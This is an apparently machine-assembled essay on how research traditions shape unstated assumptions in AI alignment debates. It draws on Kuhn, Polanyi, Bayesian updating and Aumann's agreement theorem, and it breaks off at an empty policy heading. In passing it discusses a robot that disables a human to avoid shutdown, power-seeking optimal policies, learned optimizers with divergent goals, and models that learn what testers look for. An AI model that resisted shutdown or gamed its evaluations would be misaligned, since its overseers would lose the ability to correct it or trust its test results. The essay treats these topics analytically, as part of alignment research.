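# How research background shapes unstated assumptions in AI alignment

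## Inferential distance, tacit knowledge and the four research traditions

AI alignment research tries to get artificial intelligence systems to do what their builders and users intend. The field has no standard degree, and its researchers come from empirical machine learning, mathematics, policy, and rationalist writing. The last of these is a body of essays and forum debates, centred on the website LessWrong, in which many alignment arguments first appeared. Alignment researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and which research would help. Some suspect that they disagree partly because each background leaves people with expectations they rarely state.

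A small example comes from a public online thread from 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, had argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on alignment theory, answered with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that only a fool would leave safeguards out of the objective, and that designers could add new terms when bad behavior appeared. Neither asked what the other meant by an objective. LeCun meant a part of the machine that engineers write and later edit, while Russell meant whatever the running machine acts on, which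 gives the machine a reason to keep anyone from switching it off.

In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, thought nobody in the thread had realized they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best course, given one's beliefs about its likely objectives. That would make the dispute a representational mismatch, in which people divide the subject into different concepts. Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network pioneer, who was moderating, suggested instead that LeCun and his co-author, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell might not. On that reading, they understood each other well enough and disagreed about how much risk to accept.

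### Inferential distance

Alignment researchers often attribute such failures to inferential distance, the number of steps a listener must accept before a speaker's claim makes sense. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), an essay that shaped later rationalist writing. Yudkowsky imagines a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a strong reason because they have learned a history, from Newton to Einstein, in which simple theories won. A listener without that background finds it only mildly interesting. The biologist seems arrogant to them for relying on it so heavily, and the biologist decides that the listener is an idiot.

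According to Yudkowsky, speakers underestimate inferential distance because their ancestors, who lived in bands of at most 200 people without writing, shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who had found a new oasis needed to say where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis was or why water was worth drinking. Explaining something to anyone else took about one step, so a person who made a claim with no visible support was probably lying or foolish. People still judge unfamiliar experts that way, and experts still go back one step in an explanation when they need to go back two or more.

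The evolutionary story is a conjecture, and the essay offers no data for it. The underestimate itself doesn't depend on the story, since psychologists have studied it directly in experiments on the "curse of knowledge". A bigger problem in applying the idea to alignment is that in Yudkowsky's example the speaker is right and the listener lacks the steps, whereas in a live dispute each side may think the other lacks them. A longer explanation seems unlikely to have helped between Russell and LeCun, for example. Russell had told a journalist that people had explained the argument to LeCun in very simple terms, and LeCun answered that he understood it perfectly well and thought it relevant only in a fantasy world.

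### Tacit knowledge

Inferential distance also assumes that speakers could explain the missing steps if they tried. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi doubted that they always could. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that we can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay about later work on tacit knowledge, points out that Polanyi's phrase could mean either that we cannot tell everything at once or that some of what we know can never be told.

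The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid:

- Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or it doesn't occur to them that you need to be told.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes someone who shares the customers' standards.

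Collins holds that people could in principle write down the first two kinds, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee". He allows that some future genius may find a way.

His best-known case shows how much experts can leave unsaid even when their instructions are good. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that American laboratories already had working. Everyone who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact that they had not got from written sources. For example, the inductance of a wire called the top lead mattered. Builders kept the wire short because they were copying designs that worked, and some didn't know that its length made a difference.

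*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is hardly knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. The objection is a good one and also applies to alignment. A tacit prior is an unstated expectation that guides how someone reads arguments and evidence. They may be unable to state it, and it need not be correct. Researchers may copy it along with methods that work, as the laser builders copied the short lead, and it may then be wrong for a new kind of system.

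A second dispute is about what writing something down achieves. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, steer along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by using the formula, but a fast enough robot might, and Collins thinks this makes the skill less tacit. The critical essay argues that a robot's abilities change nothing about what the human rider knows. If so, mathematicians might not recognize even an accurate description by an outsider of what they expect of an optimizer, and memorizing it would not make a newcomer think like them.

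### Priors, generalization, inductive bias and optimization

In probability theory, a prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing some piece of evidence. Bayes's rule says how to revise it:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The prior is the term P(hypothesis) on the right. Alignment researchers rarely use such numbers when they argue, and by "my prior" they usually mean what they would have bet beforehand.

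Generalization is how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that had learned to reach something red would earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might navigate equally competently to a door or to a red object, and no one could predict which from its training score.

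The learning method's inductive bias decides between the two rules. This bias is the method's tendency to prefer some of the many rules that fit its training data. Every method has one, because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. Its role is roughly that of a person's prior.

Optimization, in the broad sense, is any process that selects outcomes or designs that score high on some measure. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through settings of a neural network. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A trained network usually isn't an optimizer either, though it could become one if training happened to produce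 a network that plans. The training process and the network would then both be optimizers, and their objectives could differ.

A question about "the optimizer's objective" can have two correct answers. Turner, in *Dreams of AI alignment*, lists "objective" among the words that mislead researchers, because it can mean either a loss function (the number that training reduces) or whatever actually drives a system's choices. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games". One commenter disagreed that words were the problem, saying they knew what they meant by "expectation" and wanted people to correct arguments before vocabulary. Another, aware that people use "optimizer" in different ways, suggested asking for a typical example whenever the word comes up. So at least some researchers notice the ambiguity and have ways of handling it.

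The ambiguity matters more for language models than it did for coffee robots, because of how developers train them. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate human writing by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of it. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often demonstrations of good answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to make behavior judged good more likely. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes its use on problems with checkable answers, on tasks that require acting in the outside world, and on behavior that human raters, or AI systems standing in for them, approve of.

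Developers choose what to reward during training, but they do not write a goal into the finished model. Bengio still calls such models goal-seeking because they go on behaving as if the rewards were still coming. In a February 2026 post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that language models are unsafe precisely because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people whose text they learned from. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because LeCun means an objective that engineers build in and the system must fulfil, while Bengio means a pattern of behavior that training produces. Their different usage is hard to attribute to a difference in field, since both made their names in deep learning and shared a Turing Award for it.

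### The four traditions

A research tradition is a community that trains its members on shared methods, standards and examples. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called these examples exemplars. The sketches that follow are rough.

Newcomers to empirical machine learning read a textbook or two on deep learning, then recent conference papers, and start training models almost at once. A result in this field is a measured effect, ideally on a benchmark that others use, with comparisons showing which change produced it. Small experiments take hours or days and large training runs take weeks or months, so researchers usually find out fairly soon if a hunch about a current system is wrong. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, writes in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that people in this tradition used to assume that an agent's goals came from its reward function,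 and that giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language seemed to them a kind of category mistake.

In mathematics, the work closest to alignment is agent foundations, the study of idealized agents, their goals and their decisions. Newcomers read logic, probability, game theory and decision theory. A result is a theorem, or a definition good enough to prove theorems about. Other people can often find a mistake in a proof within days, but it may remain unclear for years whether the idealized agent resembles any real machine. Russell, though a computer scientist, argued in this style about the coffee robot: one well-defined case was enough to show that a machine can be dangerous without a built-in lust for power. When Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan, Russell asked whether 2+2 had stopped being 4. Russell was defending an existence proof, but Zador was asking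 about typical cases. Zador replied that 642 and −638 are a valid solution to X + Y = 4, but not a natural or likely one.

People who come in through rationalist writing have usually read Yudkowsky's essays and many forum posts. They count an argument as a result if it holds up in the comments, and a new distinction if other people find they need it. Comments arrive within hours, but from readers who share much of the same background. Evidence takes far longer, since many of the claims concern systems that did not exist when the claims were made. Ngo and Turner, both insiders, judge the tradition's concepts differently. Ngo thinks they turned out to describe language models better than machine learning's own concepts did, and that early exposure to machine-learning critics would have harmed the tradition's concepts. Turner no longer trusts them and advises readers to verify them.

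Policy newcomers read statutes, regulators' guidance and the history of earlier technologies, and learn how officials reach decisions. For them, a result is a proposal that a government or company adopts, or an analysis that changes what officials ask for. Adoption can take years, and even then it is often impossible to tell whether a rule prevented any harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. People with this training tend to ask who has an incentive to do the dangerous thing. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 thread, made this kind of point when he said commercial pressure pushes people to sell AI before they have got it sufficiently right.

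Many researchers belong to more than one of these traditions. Hubinger and colleagues coined concepts in the rationalist manner, wrote about them in the language of machine learning, and had support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for agent foundations. LeCun drew on the policy tradition when he argued against Russell, pointing out that societies have long used laws to set objectives for corporations and governments. Ngo wrote a paper to explain alignment ideas to machine-learning researchers and now thinks it was worth much less than he had hoped. He also divides the AI safety community into a part close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and a part close to LessWrong. A survey that assigns each respondent one background will miss most of these overlaps and divisions.

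### Two claims to test

The first claim is that training in one of these traditions changes what a person expects of optimization and generalization. Differences between the groups would not be enough to establish this, because people may pick a tradition that suits what they already believe. A one-time survey cannot separate this selection from the effect of training.

The second claim is that these expectations explain why communication fails. This needs more support than the first claim, because two people can hold very different priors and still understand each other. There are also other explanations. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces tensions in the field to different views of the threat, the methods and what is desirable. Ngo attributes some of the resistance he met to motivated reasoning, and adds that taking alignment concepts seriously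 would have had large implications for machine-learning researchers' identities and careers. A third possible explanation is unequal tolerance for risk, which is how Bengio read the 2019 thread. The first claim could well be true and the second false. In that case, getting researchers to spell out their tacit priors would teach them something about each other, but most of their disagreements would remain.

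## Theory: why shared evidence need not bring researchers together

Research background can explain disputes over alignment only if training can leave people with unstated expectations and those expectations can keep them disagreeing after they have seen the same evidence. Thomas Kuhn described how training might instill such expectations. Probability theory shows that people with different expectations can then continue to disagree, even if none of them makes a mistake in reasoning.

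### Exemplars

Physics students often say they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end. They usually get unstuck by noticing that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn thought learning to see such resemblances was the main thing students got from exercises. Newton's second law, f = ma, is little use to someone who cannot yet pick out the relevant forces and masses, and it takes a different form for a falling stone than for a pendulum. Students learn to apply it from solved problems, which Kuhn called exemplars. He doubted that rules could replace them, because a person can see that two problems are alike without being able to say how.

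Working scientists reason this way too. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see the ball as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens later modeled a solid pendulum on Galileo's idealized one, and Daniel Bernoulli modeled water flowing out of a tank on Huygens's pendulum.

In *What Can Cognitive Science Tell Us About Scientific Revolutions?* (2012), the philosopher Alexander Bird reviews psychological evidence for this picture. In a 1981 study by Chi and colleagues, for example, physics experts grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, while novices grouped them by the kinds of object involved. Bird argues that practice makes such connections automatic. An Aristotelian who sees a moving object infers that something is causing the motion, whereas a Newtonian looks for a cause only when the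 motion changes. Both may report their inference as an observation.

Recognition of this kind can be wrong. Bird compares it to the skill of art experts such as Max Friedländer, who described recognizing a painter at a glance. Only about half of Friedländer's attributions are still accepted. Bird also cites the philosopher Thomas Nickles's criticism that Kuhn's exemplars are all successes, while computer programs that reason from stored cases often keep failed analogies as well. People who have learned only from successes may not know where a resemblance stops being useful.

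If the same thing happens in alignment, someone who has trained many neural networks might see a powerful new model as a bigger version of those networks, while someone who has proved theorems about ideal agents might see it as a rough approximation of an ideal agent. Neither would feel that they had assumed anything. This is an extrapolation, because Chi's study compared experts with novices in a single field. Testing it would require comparing how experts from different fields see the same problem.

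### Incommensurability

Kuhn also made the stronger claim that rival scientific traditions can be incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* distinguishes two ways scientific theories can lack a common measure.

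- In taxonomic incommensurability, scientists sort the same things into incompatible kinds. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse. "Planets orbit the sun" made no sense in the older vocabulary.
- In methodological incommensurability, scientists judge theories by different standards, or weigh the same standards differently. Many at first rejected Newton's theory because it didn't explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes thought any theory of mechanics had to do.

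Kuhn first applied the idea of incommensurability to theories on either side of a scientific revolution. He later extended it to neighboring fields that exist at the same time, whose members learn incompatible classifications in their training. This later version is the one that would apply to alignment. A possible example is the word "objective", which machine-learning researchers and agent theorists use for different things.

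The main objection is that rival scientists often do understand and persuade each other. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that Kuhn himself described pre-revolutionary science very well in modern language. Israel Scheffler argued that two people can attach different meanings to a word and still refer to the same thing, so their claims can conflict and evidence can decide between them. In *Incommensurability*, Sankey (2006) replies that translation fails only for small clusters of technical terms, that people can understand a statement they can't translate, and that what a word refers to sometimes changes. Even so, he thinks modern accounts of reference leave little room for radical incommensurability.

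Kuhn conceded much of this. He held that incommensurable theories could still be compared, and he advised people whose communication had broken down to become translators. They should find the words that cause trouble between the groups but not within them, then explain those words in the everyday language both groups share. He later said they had to become bilingual, learning the other group's usage and keeping it separate from their own. He thought a group might win over some people, especially newcomers, with results alone if its rivals could describe those results but not explain them. But he thought few established scientists would change their minds without translation.

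That leaves the weaker claim that understanding another tradition takes a lot of work and that people can accept its conclusions without learning to think in its terms. This seems to fit alignment better. Hubinger and colleagues expressed concepts from rationalist writing in the language of machine learning, which would be hard to explain if people in one tradition could not understand the other.

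### One observation, three conclusions

People can disagree about evidence even when they use every word in the same way. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla are wondering whether a model's good behavior will survive a large gain in capability. Call this hypothesis H. All three give it a probability of 50%. They then see the model behave well in a test, which is the evidence E. Bayes's rule, with its denominator written out, is:

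P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The result depends on how probable the good behavior was if H is true and how probable it was if H is false.

Ana thinks a model whose good behavior is fragile would probably slip up in testing. She sets the likelihoods at 0.9 and 0.3, so her new probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Ben thinks developers train nearly every model until it behaves well in tests, whatever it will do later. He sets both likelihoods at 0.9 and stays at 50%. Carla suspects that spotless behavior is a sign the model has learned what testers look for, and that a model whose good behavior is more robust would make more visible mistakes. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.9, she gets 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%.

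More tests of the same kind would make Ana and Carla disagree more. The last column assumes that the results are independent once we know whether H is true.

| | P(E given H) | P(E given not H) | P(H) after one good result | P(H) after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 96% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% | 23% |

The likelihoods are the tacit assumptions. If a colleague asked for their priors, all three researchers would truthfully say 50%. Ana may never have estimated how often fragile models slip up. She may just have worked with many models whose faults were easy to find. If she and Carla don't know that their likelihoods differ, Ana might conclude that Carla ignores evidence, and Carla might think Ana is naive.

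Psychologists used to regard this pattern as irrational. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1982 claim that no sensible way of using evidence could let the same data increase a disagreement, and gives a counterexample. Two people hear a source argue that humans are changing the climate. One assumes that the source tends to be right and the other that it tends to be wrong, so their views move in opposite directions, and hearing more from the source separates them further. Carla treats a model's good behavior somewhat like the second listener treats the source.

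Evidence can still settle such disputes when the competing theories predict different observations. Oktar and colleagues give an example from astronomy, where the stars look the same size all year. People who put the earth at the center expected this because the earth would always be equally far from the stars. People who put the sun there expected it too, because they thought the stars were so distant that the earth's movement made no visible difference. The observation therefore encouraged both sides, whereas observations of Venus could distinguish between the two theories.

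For Ana, Ben and Carla, the equivalent of Venus would be to make the model much more capable and see whether it still behaves well. That would answer their question about this model, but they could easily disagree again about the next gain in capability. They also might reasonably not want to run the test if failure would be dangerous.

### Long arguments

Many arguments about advanced AI have many steps, and small differences over each step can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion follows if ten steps all hold. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while someone who gives each step 70% should give it 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

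Both people think every step is more likely true than false, and they differ by only 20 percentage points on any one step. If they discuss the steps one by one, they may never find one that seems worth a long dispute. Yet one ends up taking the argument seriously while the other almost dismisses it. A long inferential distance could produce the same outcome, but here the listener has understood every step. Forecasters often distrust multi-step arguments because small differences on each step can compound into a large difference in the conclusion.

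The phrase "assuming the earlier ones hold" matters because people often judge each step by itself, and multiplying those probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that advanced systems will plan far ahead, and that each of the ten steps is 99% likely if they do and 54% likely if they don't. Each step alone still has a 90% chance, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 72%. If the steps were perfectly correlated, it would be 90%. If the steps instead tend to fail in different circumstances, the chance that they all hold drops below the roughly 35% that independent steps would give, and can reach zero.

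A conclusion can also be true when one argument for it fails. If there are two independent ten-step arguments and either would be enough, someone who gives each step a 90% chance of holding should think there is about a 58% chance that at least one argument works. For someone who gives each step a 70% chance, the figure is about 6%. A second argument adds less when it overlaps with the first. If the two share their first five steps, the 58% falls to about 49%. So people may disagree about how many separate arguments there are, as well as about how good each one is.

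Researchers' training might affect how likely they think each step of an argument is. A mathematician is used to steps that are nearly certain once checked, and if each step is 99% likely, a ten-step argument has about a 90% chance of holding. An experimentalist who has seen many plausible ideas fail may give each step a much lower probability. This is a guess about habits, but the arithmetic is the same wherever the probabilities come from.

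### The agreement theorem

A famous theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann seems to rule out lasting disagreements between reasonable people. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors (their probabilities after taking account of evidence) for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

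The proof starts from the narrowest fact about the world that is common knowledge between the two people. Given that fact, the first person might have any of several pieces of private information, but would give the event the same probability, q₁, in every case, so the average over the cases is also q₁. The same reasoning gives q₂ for the second person. Both averages are the probability of the same event given the same fact, calculated from the same prior, so q₁ = q₂. With two different priors, the averages would use different weights and wouldn't have to match.

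Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every possible bias equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and estimates it at 1/3. Once they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep announcing and revising their estimates.

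Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still keep disagreeing. Aumann gives an example in which one person's estimate is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's number, but the second person isn't sure that the first knows the 1/3.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether real people disagree because agreement would take too long to reach, and found that it need not take long. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To come within 0.25 with a probability of 75%, they would need at most 64. The limit is the same however much the two people know. As long as the probability that they are more than ε apart exceeds δ, each message raises the average square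 of the listener's estimate by more than δε². That average can't exceed 1, which limits the number of such messages.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends the result to beliefs about many quantities at once, with a limit that does not grow with the number of quantities. But people can agree and still be wrong, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate is roughly correct. Doing the calculations may also be a bigger obstacle than having the conversation. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is impractical.

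In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they met the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob to 90% on average, but hardly anyone starts a real argument expecting that.

### Which condition fails

Researchers who tell each other their estimates and trust the answers come fairly close to common knowledge. The remaining gap need not matter much, because *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that approximate common knowledge also limits how far apart two people's estimates can be.

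Ana, Ben and Carla don't have a common prior. They can announce 75%, 50% and 40%, believe each other completely and have no private evidence left to reveal, and they will still disagree. Aumann's theorem requires them to start with the same probability for every combination of H and E, not just the 50% they all gave H. Before the test, Ana gave a 15% chance that the model would behave well now but that its good behavior would later fail. Carla gave this a 45% chance. As Aaronson points out, people with a truly common prior would also agree on how to weigh evidence and interpret ambiguous sentences.

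There is an argument that priors shouldn't differ at all. If Ana and Carla disagree because they had different careers, then they had the same prior before those careers began. Their training is just more evidence, which they could in principle share. Economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extend this reasoning as far back as conception. By this reasoning, if Ana would have believed the opposite had she joined another department, she should be less confident in her current belief.

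Aaronson rejects the idea that everyone begins with a common prior. He says that Sunday school teachers are partly setting five-year-olds' priors, and that the children aren't updating a shared prior over possible religions. Kuhn's account of exemplars suggests that scientific training could work similarly, because students learn a sense of what resembles what that they can't give a colleague as a list of facts. But I think the argument for a common prior still has some force. If Carla can't explain why her training is a better guide than Ana's to systems that nobody has built, she has some reason to move toward Ana's view.

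Aumann noted that people who respect each other often disagree about probabilities, which might be evidence against common priors. But they might also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, in which case we could infer little about their priors from the disagreement.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies agreement between people and AI systems without assuming a common prior. For two participants and one task, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the world. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million states. The lower bound he proves is far smaller, so agreement may not take that many messages.

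Nayebi's proof also relies on a disagreement eventually producing a message that surprises someone and teaches them something. That step looks doubtful for Ana and Carla. They have seen the same evidence, and once each knows how the other reads it, the other's estimate would not surprise her, so repeating their estimates would not bring them closer. They would do better to discuss why Ana puts the likelihood of good behavior from a fragile model at 0.3 and Carla puts it at 0.9.

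### Different judgments and different representations

Ana and Carla at least agree on what H means. Oktar and colleagues call a disagreement "divergence" when people reach different judgments and "misalignment" when they represent the subject differently. "Misalignment" has another meaning in AI safety, so "representational mismatch" is clearer here.

Differences in judgment are easy to measure. Researchers ask two people for a probability or an estimate and calculate the difference between their answers. Ana and Carla, for example, are 35 percentage points apart. In one psychology study, pairs of people estimated quantities such as the average income of Israeli families, and the researchers measured disagreement as the gap between each pair's estimates.

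Researchers usually measure a representation by asking each person how similar various pairs of items are, then checking how well different people's ratings correlate. Two people might experience red differently but agree that it is closer to purple than to green. Their ratings would match, and the difference in experience wouldn't stop them from communicating. A 2022 study of politics used a related method, comparing how strongly people associated topics such as gay rights and gun ownership. Alignment researchers could rate how similar "reward", "goal", "objective" and "intention" are. A machine-learning researcher might rate "reward" and "goal" as similar, while an agent theorist might rate them as very different.

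Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other. Early astronomers who put the earth at the center predicted much the same planetary positions as those who put the sun there, so a survey of their predictions would have found agreement. Two people can also share the part of a representation that a study measures and still reach different judgments. Oktar and colleagues imagine two people who both believe that vaccines come from scientific research but disagree about making them compulsory, because only one trusts scientists.

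People may often mean different things even by ordinary words. An earlier draft of *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Marti and colleagues of words for common animals and politicians. The study suggested that the population holds 10 to 30 versions of a typical concept, and that people wrongly assume others share their own. A second study found that differences in word meaning predicted communication failures. Neither study covered technical terms, which experts define more carefully, so the figures may not carry over to alignment.

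The boundary between the two kinds of disagreement is not sharp. Oktar and colleagues count different assumptions about how evidence bears on a hypothesis as a difference in representation, which would include Ana and Carla's disagreement. Ana and Carla's case is still worth separating from one in which people mean different things by H, because they can compare likelihoods immediately. If Ana took "good behavior" to mean passing tests and Carla took it to mean having good intentions, comparing numbers would mislead them until they noticed the difference.

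### From a possible cause to an actual one

None of this can show that tacit priors caused any particular dispute, because different combinations of priors and readings of the evidence can produce the same disagreement. Someone who is 75% confident in H after seeing good behavior might have started at 50% and read the evidence as Ana did, or started at 75% and, like Ben, learned nothing from it.

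Researchers might also have a stake in the answer. Besides different priors, Aaronson lists dishonesty, self-deception, mistrust, vague language, indifference to the truth and ordinary cognitive bias among the reasons people disagree. Some of these would have observable effects that different priors would not. For instance, if Ana and Carla differ only in their likelihoods, they should be able to predict each other's reactions to new results once they have compared numbers, and changing employers should make no difference.

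Even a proven difference in likelihoods would not show whether Carla's training taught her to distrust good test results or whether she chose her field because she already distrusted them.

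## Evidence from texts: what each tradition assumes about optimization

If a research tradition teaches unstated expectations, some of them should be visible in what its newcomers read. Textbooks and essays are imperfect evidence, because readers don't absorb everything and authors seldom list what they take for granted, so the assumptions have to be inferred from definitions and examples. The typical optimizer in these texts seems to differ across the four traditions: a training procedure in machine learning, an ideal agent in mathematics, something like natural selection in rationalist writing, and a person with an incentive in policy.

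### Machine learning: the training procedure

Training a neural network starts with a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on its examples. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, moved slightly. It then moves all of them a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

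A computer trains a neural network by changing it thousands or millions of times. Programmers call the code that makes these changes "the optimizer", and the trained network is what it produces. An engineer who complains that an optimizer is too aggressive probably means that the changes are too large, and will turn down a setting.

People in this tradition know that lowering the loss is a means to an end. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, explains that developers reduce the loss on training examples in the hope of doing better on new ones. If training goes on too long, performance on new examples can get worse while the training loss keeps falling. The standard remedy is early stopping, in which developers test the network on held-back examples during training and stop when the results no longer improve.

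Someone who learned this might well see too much optimization as a routine problem that shows up on a graph and is easy to fix. The textbook doesn't state this; it is an inference about habits of thought. The fix works only if the held-out examples measure what people want.

The language changes in reinforcement learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook describes as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The learner is called an agent, and the reward sounds like its goal. A student can therefore learn two views of a network in the same department, one as a product of optimization and the other as something that pursues a goal.

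### Agent foundations: the agent that finds the best option

Mathematical work on agents usually starts with a set of possible actions and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Turner described such an agent as an AI that considers a range of outcomes it could bring about and uses a rule to work out which is best. The mathematical definition doesn't specify how the agent finds the best action or how long that takes.

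Turner thought that maximizing an objective was an unnatural way to get the properties people want from an advanced AI. Yet his best-known theorem, on power-seeking, is about optimal policies. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an optimal policy does as well as possible. The theorem therefore leaves open whether training would produce anything close to an optimal policy.

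A definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter has a similar form. They score an agent by its expected reward in every computable environment, added up with these weights:

intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

Here K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. That length depends on which idealized computer runs the program. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of computer is restricted, and proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version. In such results, no agent does better than any other when every environment counts equally. Even in this abstract setting, researchers have to decide what sort of world to expect before they can rank agents.

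Proofs about ideal agents often concern unlimited computation, unlimited experience or the worst case that the assumptions allow. Someone used to these proofs may therefore ask whether a harmful plan scores highest under a flawed objective, because an ideal agent will choose that plan however rare such plans are. An experimentalist would be more likely to ask how often a real system finds such a plan. Both questions are reasonable, but they call for different evidence. Russell and Zador argued past each other in roughly this way in 2019.

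### Rationalist writing: a general power

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines optimization without mentioning training or utility. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much some process "prefers" them, and count those at least as good as the one that happened. Then:

optimization power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good)

An outcome in the top half is worth one bit, and each further bit halves the size of the target. A one-in-a-million outcome is worth about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. Yudkowsky points out that most optimization processes do far better than one in a trillion. You would need vastly more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters in a book.

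The formula applies equally to an engineer, a chess program and natural selection. Much rationalist writing uses natural selection as the model case because it produces extremely improbable things, such as rabbits, without any foresight. This is an interpretation, but a reader who learns about optimization from this example may come to see it as one kind of power that can appear in very different systems, with or without human motives. The formula takes the preferences as given and implies nothing about whether they will be good for people.

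One objection from commenters on the essay was that the number of bits ignores how many attempts a process made. Someone who tries a million random designs and keeps the best gets about 20 bits, and so does someone who finds an equally good design on the first try. Yudkowsky treated effort as a separate matter, and in a follow-up essay he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Another commenter pointed out that climbing a single hill seems easier than finding the highest peak among many, although both can get the same number of bits.

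A third objection was to Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. If you know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits of optimization, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries.

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems, but he offered it as a standard to reason with, much as people use Bayes's rule without doing the full calculation. In alignment, a person can talk about an AI with "more optimization power" without specifying how anyone would build it. A machine-learning researcher may find such a claim hard to assess because their expectations are mostly about particular training methods.

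### Policy: people with incentives

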